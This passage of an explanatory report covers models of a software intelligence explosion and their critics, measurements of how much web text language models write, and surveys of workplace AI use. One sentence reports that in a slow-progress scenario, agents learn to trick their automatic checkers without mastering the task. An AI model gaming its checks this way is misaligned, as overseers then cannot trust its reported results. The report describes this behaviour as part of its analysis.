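| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months |

Even in the bottom row, software becomes 32 times as efficient in just under five years, so a loop that slows down could still change a great deal.

The top row can't continue forever, because if *r* stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 months. Chan and colleagues accept that such models break down at the extreme, and that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits. *AI 2027* gives an example of how abruptly this could happen. If human researchers would take five to ten years to reach the limits, AI working a hundred times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days and then stall.

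An explosion can therefore be fast but small. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) treat its course as depending on how much automation initially speeds up research, the value of *r*, and how far software is from its limits.

### How well anyone knows *r*

Eth and Davidson conclude from the record of research on algorithms that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means that *r* could be above 1. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the papers' agreement isn't independent confirmation.

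Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three. But the 90 percent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

The estimates could also be too high or too low. Researchers had more and more computing power in the years the data come from, so some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from the chips. If so, *r* would be lower with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*. It is also difficult to count the researchers. Ho and Whitfill use the number of people who have published papers in a field, which misses anyone who contributed from a neighbouring one.

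Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and calculate that each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

The simpler formula above gives 82 percent for the same *r* of about 1.39. The results differ because their average implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with their own warning that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the speed of progress, and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. Whether *r* is 1.4 or 0.7 matters far more to the argument than a difference of six months.

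### Ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the claim that growth will keep accelerating for a long time is extraordinary, so it requires extraordinary evidence. He also points out that good ideas usually become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Computer chips are the standard example. Their density kept doubling for decades, but each doubling came to require many times more researchers than in the early 1970s.

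The model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At *r* = 1.5, progress still accelerates because the workforce grows fast enough to more than compensate. Human institutions have never expanded a workforce that fast. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. They think a fully automated workforce could grow that much in months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency improvements.

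This is a good reply to the idea that diminishing returns must prevent an explosion, but it doesn't provide the extraordinary evidence that Thorstad asks for. As Chan and colleagues concede, economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

The model handles another of Thorstad's objections less well. He argues that huge increases in computing power have often produced only steady, modest gains in what machines can do, for instance in chess, so doubling efficiency might fall well short of doubling research ability. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to software quality, but they call this "potentially questionable" where the gains come from more capable systems instead of cheaper ones. They add that the assumption could instead understate the gains,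 because a vast number of mediocre researchers may never equal one genius.

### Waiting for chips

Researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments use the same scarce chips as everything else. A hypothetical ten-week project might involve four weeks of coding, four of running experiments and two of deciding what to do. If AI makes the coding 30 times as fast, the project still takes just over six weeks. If AI also makes the decisions 30 times as fast, it takes 4.2 weeks. Even a far more intelligent AI could not get it below four weeks without shorter or fewer experiments.

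More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, but whether this solves the problem depends on how large experiments have to be. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1 percent of the computing power of the biggest training run, measured by what that power can achieve. Software that is twice as efficient makes the biggest run twice as powerful, so the experiment has to become twice as powerful too, which cancels the saving. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest runs.

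Nobody knows whether the need for large experiments would slow automated AI research. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. But some methods work well in a small model and fail in a large one, and only an expensive test can reveal the problem. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask for more data.

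In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, and each is a better researcher than any human. But a shortage of chips for experiments limits the whole workforce to a fiftyfold speed-up in AI research. *AI 2027* thus assumes that the shortage slows the intelligence explosion without stopping it. This assumption could be wrong even if the paper is right about everything AI will be able to do.

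### Steps that take time

Other steps take a long time no matter how many researchers work on them. A large training run can last three months or more, while the fifth doubling in the table for *r* = 1.5 takes 2.4 months. A company that had to train each model from scratch would soon fall behind that schedule, unless each new model brought several doublings at once.

Eth and Davidson think there are ways around this. Developers can keep improving an existing model instead of starting again, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, and more efficient training could make the runs shorter. Chan and colleagues mention the same possibilities but say it is unclear how far these methods can be pushed.

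*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows mathematically that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, meaning the time it takes to go around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. If every round takes at least a month, that kind of growth is impossible. However, Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so a minimum generation time doesn't guarantee that growth will be gradual.

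Some tasks may also remain difficult to automate. In *AI 2027*, the best human researchers still contribute judgement in June 2027, and removing people completely would slow research by half. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion despite such tasks. They have no data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate or how much those tasks will slow research.

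They conclude that a software-driven explosion has a coherent path that fits the existing evidence, but that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for one, though newer systems are probably approaching it. The companies hold much of the missing evidence. To estimate *r* properly, outsiders would need to know how the companies divide their research spending between human staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, and to prepare ways of slowing automated research in case it accelerates.

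### From AI research to everything else

Even if self-improvement produces a brilliant AI researcher, that system might still be bad at running a hospital. AI research suits machine learning unusually well because an agent can change code, run it and quickly find out whether the score went up. A hospital manager may wait months to find out that a new rota is making nurses quit.

CFG's slow-progress scenario rests partly on this difference. In that scenario, developers train agents with automatic checkers, but each field needs its own checker, and the agents often learn to trick it without mastering the task. Chan and colleagues partly agree. They expect fast feedback to work for AI research, but they think progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive real-world results.

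In *AI 2027*, the automated researchers get around the problem by inventing better ways to learn. Agent-3 discovers algorithms that narrow the gap in learning efficiency between people and machines, and Agent-5 can quickly teach itself an unfamiliar field from existing materials. This is possible, since an AI researcher would study learning methods. But the scenario assumes the discovery, and the *r* model can't support that assumption because it measures how efficient the software is, not which skills it has.

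*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a broader claim, that AI that could replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They say AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, and even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for laboratory experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulators.

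Everyday correspondence needs much less of this transfer than medicine does, so in the rapid scenario an intelligence explosion matters less for Marta's messages than for the rest of her day. The systems that redesign the city's parking and replace the manufacturer's buyers would need knowledge of local streets and suppliers that no AI laboratory has.

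## Measurements of how much text language models write

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of pages on the public web in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The paper examines 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an archive that regularly scans the public web. The pages come from 71 scans between January 2019 and August 2026, and each has at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words.

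The share barely changed until early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. It then grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025, and afterwards by 8.1 points a year.

Most of the growth in AI text came from obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six groups by how many others link to them, giving more weight to links from sites that are widely linked themselves. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the most central group, which includes WordPress.org and the European Union's site, and on 27.5 percent in the least central group. The two least central groups, which include the sites of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor, hold about 70 percent of the pages and account for 79 percent of the increase since the end of 2021.

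This fits the argument that people hand over writing because it saves them time or money. The European Union employs people to write, while a roofer who needs a page about gutters has to write it after work or pay someone. Public institutions also use less AI text than businesses do. It appeared on about 6 percent of pages on .edu and .gov addresses, compared with 29.5 percent on .com. The share was 33 percent for pages only in English and 17 percent for pages with no English, though the second figure is much less certain because detectors work worse in other languages.

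### How detectors get it wrong

A detector is a program that judges from the wording of a text whether a model was involved. It will miss some AI text and flag some text that people wrote. Its sensitivity is the share of AI text it catches, and its specificity is the share of human text it correctly passes. The pages it flags are therefore a mixture:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

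Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.60 flags 10 percent of pages. The true share is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 15 percent. Out of 1,000 pages, models wrote or helped write about 153. The detector catches 92 of those and wrongly flags 8 of the other 847, for a total of 100.

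Small changes in the error rates can matter a great deal. Every row in this table assumes that 10 percent of pages were flagged, and the error rates are invented for illustration.

| Specificity | Sensitivity | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 10 percent |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 15 percent |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 31 percent |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 9 percent |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 percent |

In the bottom row, mistakes about human pages account for every flag.

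Visokay and colleagues measured specificity using pages from before 2022. Hardly anyone published AI text then, so they treated nearly all flags on those pages as mistakes. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of the older pages that were only in English and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. They also ran a more accurate commercial detector on 20,100 of the older pages, and it flagged two. To measure sensitivity, they used collections of texts of known origin. Open Pangram detected 72 percent of the AI texts in a large English collection but only 36 percent of those in other languages. Their statistical model uses these error rates to correct the estimates, allowing for differences between kinds of pages.

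The estimate is weakest in its assumption about the detector's error rates after 2022. A rise in flags could mean that there is more AI text, or that the detector is wrongly flagging more human text, which might happen if people pick up phrases from models, as Hancock and colleagues expected. Visokay and colleagues assume that the error rates changed once, at the start of 2022, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, nearly all versions of their model give between 22.3 and 24.2 percent. If the error rates never changed, the estimate is 27.7 percent, though that version fits the data much worse. When they let specificity drift gradually in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent. We can't tell from the flags alone which assumption is right, so the reported margin of 22.9 to 24.4 percent is too narrow.

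Free detectors could also be missing more AI text than before as language models improve and spread. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a program that classifies whole websites using Binoculars, a free detector that Visokay and colleagues also use alongside Open Pangram. The program recognised nearly all the sites that He and Govindan made in April 2025 with an AI tool from the website builder Wix. After Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, the program recognised none of 67 new sites. A commercial detector identified all of them, but classifying 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 to run Binoculars.

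Detectors' error rates also depend on who is writing. Liang (2026) reports in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* that seven widely used detectors, tested in the early days of ChatGPT, wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, and those detectors tended to classify predictable text as machine-written. Correcting estimates with the average writer's error rate would therefore overstate how much people with limited English use AI.

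### Pew's lower figure

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, reports a much lower total. In a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among the pages published since ChatGPT came out, the share was over a third. In samples from early 2026, it was about 9 percent on .com addresses and about 1 percent on .edu and .gov.

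Pew used the same archive and main detector as Visokay and colleagues. It looked only at English pages, so its 10 percent should be compared with their 33 percent for English, which makes the gap even wider.

Pew's figure is lower partly because it is the share of pages the detector flagged, without correction for the detector's mistakes. But correction alone can't plausibly raise 10 percent to 33, because a detector with a specificity of 0.99 would have to miss more than 70 percent of AI pages to produce that gap.

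The two teams also count different pages. Visokay and colleagues leave out pages with little text, such as menus and login screens, which removes about 42 percent of what Common Crawl captures. They calculate that the same detector would have flagged 13 to 19 percent if they had kept all the English captures. That range is still above Pew's 10 percent, although they describe it as bracketing Pew's figure, so some of the gap remains unexplained.

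Results on older pages may help explain the rest of the gap. Pew's detector flagged about 1 percent of .com pages in 2021, while Visokay and colleagues' version flagged about 5 percent of English .com pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text. Pew probably set a stricter threshold or prepared the text differently. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more AI text, especially text that a person wrote and a model only edited. The published figures aren't detailed enough to calculate how much of the gap this explains.

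Pew also counted features that readers often associate with chatbots. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes became about twice as common on English-language pages, and the use of words such as "delve" and "testament" more than doubled. These counts don't depend on a detector, so they are separate evidence that the language of the web has changed. They can't be used to determine how many pages models wrote, because people also write this way and may now be copying the models.

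### New pages and old ones

Most of the web is older than ChatGPT, so studies that look only at new material find higher shares of AI text. If Pew's older pages contain almost no AI text, its two figures imply that pages published since ChatGPT's release make up less than about 30 percent of its sample (10 percent divided by a third).

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language websites from the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages. By mid-2025, models had written or helped to write about 35 percent of new websites, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. According to Visokay and colleagues, the marketing firm Graphite found that nearly half of new English-language articles were mainly AI-generated, and that this share stayed roughly level from early 2025 to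 early 2026.

He and Govindan use a stricter standard, counting a website only if models wrote most or all of its informational text, which they judge from 15 of its pages. Among sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022, 2 percent met this standard. The share reached 25 percent for sites from the first half of 2025, then dipped, and was 20.9 percent for those from the first seven months of 2026. They suspect that the share dipped because their program can't recognise text from newer models, and they treat all their figures as lower bounds.

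| Source | What it counts | Share with AI text | Corrected for detector error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24 percent | Yes |
| Pew Research Center | All English pages, July 2026 | 10 percent | No |
| Pew Research Center | English pages published since ChatGPT, July 2026 | Over a third | No |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | About 35 percent | No |
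| He and Govindan | New English websites that are mostly AI text, early 2026 | 20.9 percent | No |

AI's share of all web pages can keep rising after its share of new pages has levelled off. For example, a web might have 100 pages, 10 of them written by AI. Every year 20 random pages disappear and 20 new ones replace them, half of them written by AI. This web would have 18 AI pages after one year, about 24 after two and about 30 after three. Graphite's plateau and the growth that Visokay and colleagues found could therefore both be real. But the yearly gains in this example shrink from 8 to 6 to 5, so if the plateau lasts, growth in AI's share of the whole web should eventually slow too.

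Counting pages also gives a lot of weight to a few busy publishers. He and Govindan found 18 sites that send their advertising revenue to the same account and have together published over 290,000 posts. Each site covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to an invented author with an AI-generated portrait. About 80 percent of the mostly-AI sites they examined had a clear financial motive, compared with 60 percent of other sites. Some of the growth in AI text therefore consists of pages their publishers would never have written by hand. These pages raise the AI share of the web without replacing anybody's writing, while the gradual scenario is about people handing over writing they already do.

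### Complaints, press releases and newspapers

Letters to institutions are closer to everyday communication than websites are. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 687,241 complaints that consumers sent to a US financial regulator, as well as corporate press releases, LinkedIn job advertisements and United Nations press releases.

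They estimated the AI share of a whole collection from its word frequencies, without judging each document separately. Suppose, for example, that people use "meticulous" in 1 sentence out of 10,000 and models use it in 51. If it appears in 11 sentences out of 10,000 in some collection, models probably wrote about 20 percent of the sentences, because (11 − 1) / (51 − 1) = 0.2. The actual method combines many words. Real increases can be larger than the elevenfold one in this example. Liang's dissertation reports that "meticulous" became about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence in the peer reviews for a 2024 machine learning conference.

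In the complaints, the AI share rose from almost nothing to 15.3 percent by August 2023, but had reached only 17.7 percent a year later. On Newswire, a service that distributes press releases, it peaked at 24.3 percent in December 2023 and was 23.8 percent the following September. In United Nations press releases, it rose from 3.1 percent in early 2023 to 10.1 percent by that autumn, then climbed slowly to 13.7 percent. In job advertisements from small firms, it levelled off between 6 and 10 percent in 2023, but those data end that October.

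The complaints resemble the citizen's letter in Hellström's permit appeal. Less than two years after ChatGPT's release, models were writing or substantially changing more than a sixth of the text in these complaints. The data don't show whether the officials used models to read them.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the levelling off may have occurred because most people willing to use models had already started, or because newer models produce text that is harder to detect. Later data count against the first explanation, at least for the web. AI text there grew faster after January 2025 than before, and He and Govindan found that the share of mostly-AI sites among new websites kept rising until the first half of 2025. AI use may still have reached its limit in press releases and complaints but not on websites. For example, a company's press office may have settled into using a model for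 certain paragraphs while website builders were still adding AI tools.

Newspapers use less AI text. Visokay and colleagues cite work by Jenna Russell and co-authors, who ran a detector on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. About 9 percent of the articles showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers. Small firms also used models more in LinkedIn job advertisements. Models helped write only 3 to 4 percent of the text across all firms, but 10 to 15 percent for some kinds of job among small firms founded after 2015. Models seem to spread fastest where nobody's job is mainly to write. This fits the gradual scenario, since most everyday correspondence comes from people whose main job isn't writing.

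### Extending the line

If the share of pages with AI text keeps growing by 8.1 points a year from 24 percent in August 2026, it will reach 50 percent in late 2029. This projection is weak evidence, because the same rate would take the share past 100 percent in early 2036. Growth must slow before then, and the data don't show when.

A straight-line forecast would also have been wrong recently. In January 2025 the share was about 11 percent and had been growing by 4.6 points a year. Extending that trend would have given 18 percent for August 2026, which is 6 points too low. A forecast made the same way now could just as easily be too high. If AI keeps writing about half of new pages, as in Graphite's data, its share of all pages will approach half ever more slowly and might not reach it for decades.

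Trends also differ widely across the web. On .gov addresses the share rose from 2.5 percent in early 2024 to 5.8 percent in August 2026, and at that pace it would reach half in about 2060. The 24 percent starting point is also uncertain, because it depends on how detectors' error rates have changed. Still, the web is clearly far below the 90 percent that a widely repeated prediction gave for 2026, which a later section discusses.

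### Messages, readers and editors

None of these studies measures private communication. Common Crawl can't collect emails, text messages or anything behind a login, and it misses many of the large social media platforms. Detectors also need a reasonable amount of text. Open Pangram, for example, requires at least 50 words, so it couldn't classify a short text message even if someone posted it publicly. People may use models far more for private messages than for web pages, because nobody else is looking, or far less, because a text to a friend takes seconds to write. Measuring how much of their working time people spend with AI requires surveys and usage records.

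A page may exist without anyone reading it. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30 percent of the time on the most central group of sites, which holds only about 4 percent of the pages. Weighting each group by this time instead of by its number of pages lowers the 24 percent to between 16 and 21 percent. But people don't follow links at random, and many arrive through a search engine. In 2025, He and Govindan put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing and found that 13.6 percent of the sites they could classify were mostly AI text. For 44 percent of the questions, at least one such site appeared among the first ten results. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than other sites, so readers do come across AI text.

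The studies also don't distinguish text that a model wrote from text that it only edited. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model. One detector, Open Pangram, flagged a quarter or more of the documents in which the model had produced less than a quarter of the text. Another, Binoculars, flagged fewer than half of those in which the model had produced more than three quarters. A flag isn't a reliable sign of who did most of the writing. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the detector's result can't establish whether that is true.

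For the gradual scenario, it matters even more whether a person read the text before it went out. The rabbit breeder's text and the egg site's posts are both counted as AI text in the count of web pages, even though the breeder may have corrected every sentence of a model's draft and the egg site's owner has probably never opened most of the posts.

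## Surveys and usage records of how people use language models

About half of American workers use AI in their jobs, but it takes up only a small part of their working time. In the second quarter of 2026, 52 percent told the polling company Gallup that they used it at work and 15 percent that they used it every day, as Semafor (2026) reports. Writing, editing and research were the most common uses. In a different survey from the same quarter, workers used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video, in 6.3 percent of all work hours, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

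The gradual scenario requires people to choose models for most of their messages and tasks. That seems close going by Gallup's figure, but still far off going by the share of hours.

### What counts as using AI

In Gallup's autumn 2025 survey of more than 22,000 workers, nearly half used AI at work at least a few times a year, about a quarter at least a few times a week, and 12 percent daily, according to The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*. In 2023, only 21 percent had used it even occasionally.

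The same article describes two people who use AI at work, only one of whom has it write her messages. Joyce Hatzidakis, an art teacher in California, scribbles a note to a parent, tells a chatbot what tone she wants, rereads the result and has it edited again if it isn't right. She says fewer parents complain. Gene Walinski, who works in a Home Depot store in Florida, consults an AI assistant on his phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions about electrical supplies.

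The Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, asks employed people every quarter whether they use generative AI for their job. In May 2026, 45.2 percent said yes (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The survey's figure for the end of 2025 was about 41 percent, while *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) put use at that time in the mid-to-high 30s. Use is also common in South Korea, where *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found that 51.8 percent of workers use generative AI for work.

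The figures for firms are much lower. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau's business survey. The Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has asked about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only to answer emails could have said no to the old question and yes to the new one, so part of any rise across that date comes from the change in wording.

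### Firms, workers, hours and messages

These shares can differ widely even when they describe the same people. Suppose a town has one firm with 110 employees and nine firms with 10 each. The large firm has bought an AI system, which 60 of its employees use. Another 20 people, at the small firms, use a chatbot on their own phones. Each of the 80 users spends 5 hours of a 40-hour week with AI. Every employee in the town sends 100 work emails a week, and the users have a model draft half of theirs.

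| Unit | Calculation | Share that uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1 of 10 | 10 percent |
| Workers | 80 of 200 | 40 percent |
| Work hours | 400 of 8,000 | 5 percent |
| Emails | 4,000 of 20,000 | 20 percent |

The gradual scenario is about emails and the similar share of them that recipients have a model read, while the surveys measure firms, workers and hours.

The share of working hours people spend using a model can be much lower than the share of messages they write with one, because a useful model makes writing faster. If someone writes ten emails by hand in 50 minutes and another ten with a model in 10 minutes, the model helps with half the emails but takes up only a sixth of the time. A low share of hours does show that people don't currently spend most of their working day supervising models, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to do eventually.

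The hours figure also depends on memory. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming explain that people who used generative AI for work in the past week report how many days they used it and roughly how long they actively used it on those days. The average of 6.3 percent is about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week, but it includes workers who don't use the technology. In that quarter, 39.2 percent of workers had used it in the past week. If they worked as many hours as everybody else, they used it for about 16 percent of their work time, or a little over six hours a week.

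Workers estimated that AI saved them 2.2 percent of all work hours, which is less than an hour a week per worker. They may not do more work as a result. In South Korea, Suh and Oh found that generative AI cut working time by 3.8 percent, but the time people saved was almost unrelated to how much more they produced. Workers mostly used the saved time for leisure on the job. In the Gallup report *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. This is consistent with models drafting documents while colleagues still deal with each other directly, though frequent users may be the people AI suits best.

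### Widespread but shallow

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and ticked the ones they did, then the ones generative AI regularly helped them with.

Bick and colleagues call the pattern "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, over a fifth of workers use generative AI, but the share of workers who use AI for a given task they do never exceeds 70 percent. The highest shares are for reading and writing. AI is used by 61.3 percent of workers who read documents to gather technical information, 60.7 percent of those who prepare research reports, and 45.1 percent of those who edit written material. The reading figure matters here because the gradual scenario requires people to use models for reading as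 well as writing.

People who handle other people's correspondence use AI much less. At work, 7.6 percent of receptionists and information clerks use it, compared with 80.4 percent of public relations specialists. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a Washington Center for Equitable Growth summary of the same research, reports a share of 16.8 percent among medical secretaries and administrative assistants, although a common method of predicting use from job descriptions gives 61 percent. This suggests that the spread of AI depends on more than whether it could do the writing in a job.

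The kind of task explains only about 11 percent of the variation in who uses AI for what. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13 percent, and accounting for differences between individual respondents raises it to 44 percent, so some people use AI for many of their tasks while colleagues in the same job use it for none.

Bick and colleagues think experience accounts for part of this, because someone who has learned to use a chatbot for one task finds it easier to try another. People who had used generative AI for six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in comparable jobs. Keen people also tend to start earlier, so the difference could reflect enthusiasm more than learning. In a stricter test, people were more likely to use AI for a given task, and to use it at home, if their other tasks were ones that people often use AI for. This is better evidence, but it still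 assumes that enthusiasts within a broad occupational group don't tend to move into jobs with many such tasks.

If experience does spread use from task to task, the average user should spend more and more time with AI. But Bick and colleagues find that average weekly hours per work user have been flat since late 2024, though people may be getting more done in those hours. Since then, the share of workers using AI has grown by 46 percent and the share of hours by about 54 percent, so new users account for most of the growth. The FRED Blog instead concludes from the rising totals that existing users are using the tools more.

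### What people ask chatbots to do

Company records of what people type into a chatbot don't depend on anyone's memory. In June 2025, 24 percent of messages to ChatGPT were about writing, down from 36 percent earlier, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Among work-related messages, the share was 40 percent. Although the overall share fell, the number of messages about writing still rose if the total grew by more than half. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 24 percent is 600 million messages about writing.

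That figure counts requests, and a person may make six of them while writing one letter. Many also start from text a person has already written. Editing or critiquing text was the most common kind of writing request, followed by personal writing such as emails and social media posts, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

Together, the two kinds of evidence give a rough estimate of how much work time people spend writing with AI. If writing took up 40 percent of the time people spend with AI at work, the same as its share of work messages, writing with AI would account for about 2.5 percent of all work hours (0.063 × 0.40), or one hour a week. This assumes that a writing request takes as long as any other and that the mid-2025 pattern still held a year later.

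The records are less informative about how much people delegate. OpenAI sorts messages into "asking" (the user wants information or advice), "doing" (the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task) and "expressing" (the user wants neither). In June 2025, 49 percent of messages were asking and 40 percent were doing. A tenant's request to draft a complaint to the landlord counts as doing, even though the tenant still reads the draft and decides whether to send it. The 40 percent therefore includes both drafts that people review and tasks that the model finishes alone, so it can't show how many people have moved from reviewing drafts to delegating whole tasks. OpenAI's figures also leave out its coding agent, Codex, and the accounts that employers pay for, where users probably delegate whole tasks more often.

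The most common use of language models differs between companies' records. Bick and colleagues compared how three companies sort chats into a standard list of 332 work activities. The largest category was editing documents for OpenAI (15.1 percent), designing computer systems for Anthropic (16.7 percent), and gathering information for Microsoft (23.2 percent). This may be because programmers and office staff prefer different products. The companies also count differently, as OpenAI classifies single messages and the other two classify whole conversations.

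Bick and colleagues argue that the sorting itself goes wrong because the software usually can't identify the user's occupation. A lawyer who asks for help with a contract is counted under "editing", although only 2.4 percent of workers have an occupation that officially includes that activity. This is an error for a labour economist, but it hardly matters for the question of who writes everyday messages, because editing a contract with a model is mediation whatever the person's job title. The sources agree that writing is a major use. Earlier rounds of the Real-Time survey found it to be the most common activity that people did with generative AI, and Gallup also lists it among the main uses.

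### Where the curve might level off

Technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Only a few people use them at first, growth is fastest when about half of the eventual users have joined, and it slows down once few are left to join. The usual formula is:

share = ceiling / (1 + e^(−speed × (time − midpoint)))

The ceiling is the share of people who will ever use the technology, and the midpoint is the date when half of them do. Early on, rapid adoption toward a low ceiling looks almost the same as slow adoption toward a high one. The table shows two curves fitted to the Real-Time survey's results for August 2024 and May 2026, using invented ceilings of 60 and 95 percent of workers.

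| | Aug 2024 | Aug 2025 | May 2026 | Aug 2026 | May 2030 | May 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 60 percent | 33.3 | 40.5 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 58 | 60 |
| Ceiling of 95 percent | 33.3 | 40.0 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 71 | 90 |
| Survey result | 33.3 | 37.4 | 45.2 | 40.5 | | |

The curves differ by about half a point until August 2026, far too little for a survey of this size to detect, but they are 30 points apart ten years later.

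The survey's latest result is about six points off both curves. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 40.5 percent of workers used generative AI for their job in August 2026, almost 5 points fewer than in May, and the share of work hours fell from 6.3 to 5.3 percent. With about 3,500 workers in each round, chance would rarely produce such a large fall. Use rose between May and August the year before, which makes summer holidays a less likely explanation. Either some people stopped using it for work, or the August sample differed from the earlier ones in a way that the survey's weighting didn't correct. A smaller dip in late 2024 reversed within six months, so it is too early to call this one a plateau.

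Growth in use among all working-age adults has also slowed. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that use rose by 10 percentage points in the year to August 2025, to 54.6 percent. By August 2026 it had reached 60.8 percent, a gain of about 6 points. This slowdown is consistent with the upper half of an S-curve, but the evidence for it depends heavily on the same odd August survey.

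The Real-Time survey copies questions about computers that the US government asked between 1984 and 2003, to allow a comparison between generative AI and the personal computer. According to the Harvard tracker, generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. It reached that level in early 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT came out, which implies about ten years for computers. Generative AI had a large advantage, because most people who wanted to try a chatbot already owned a device to use it on. Fast early adoption also doesn't show how widespread use will become. The share of AI text in complaints to the US financial regulator, for instance, rose quickly in 2023 and then nearly levelled off.

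The number of users and the share of messages can also level off at different points. Use could stop growing at 60 percent of workers while those workers hand over more and more of their correspondence to models, or it could reach 95 percent and consist mostly of looking things up.

### People who don't use models

In May 2026, 38 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 didn't use generative AI for anything. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 54 percent of employees in a study by Gallup and two other organisations said they had never used AI at work. This is hard to reconcile with Gallup's other result, that 52 percent use it, unless the studies differ in timing or wording.

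Only some of the people who don't use AI have refused it. A fast-food cook may have nothing to write, a nurse's employer may forbid chatbots, and a novelist may dislike them. The surveys group all three together as non-users.

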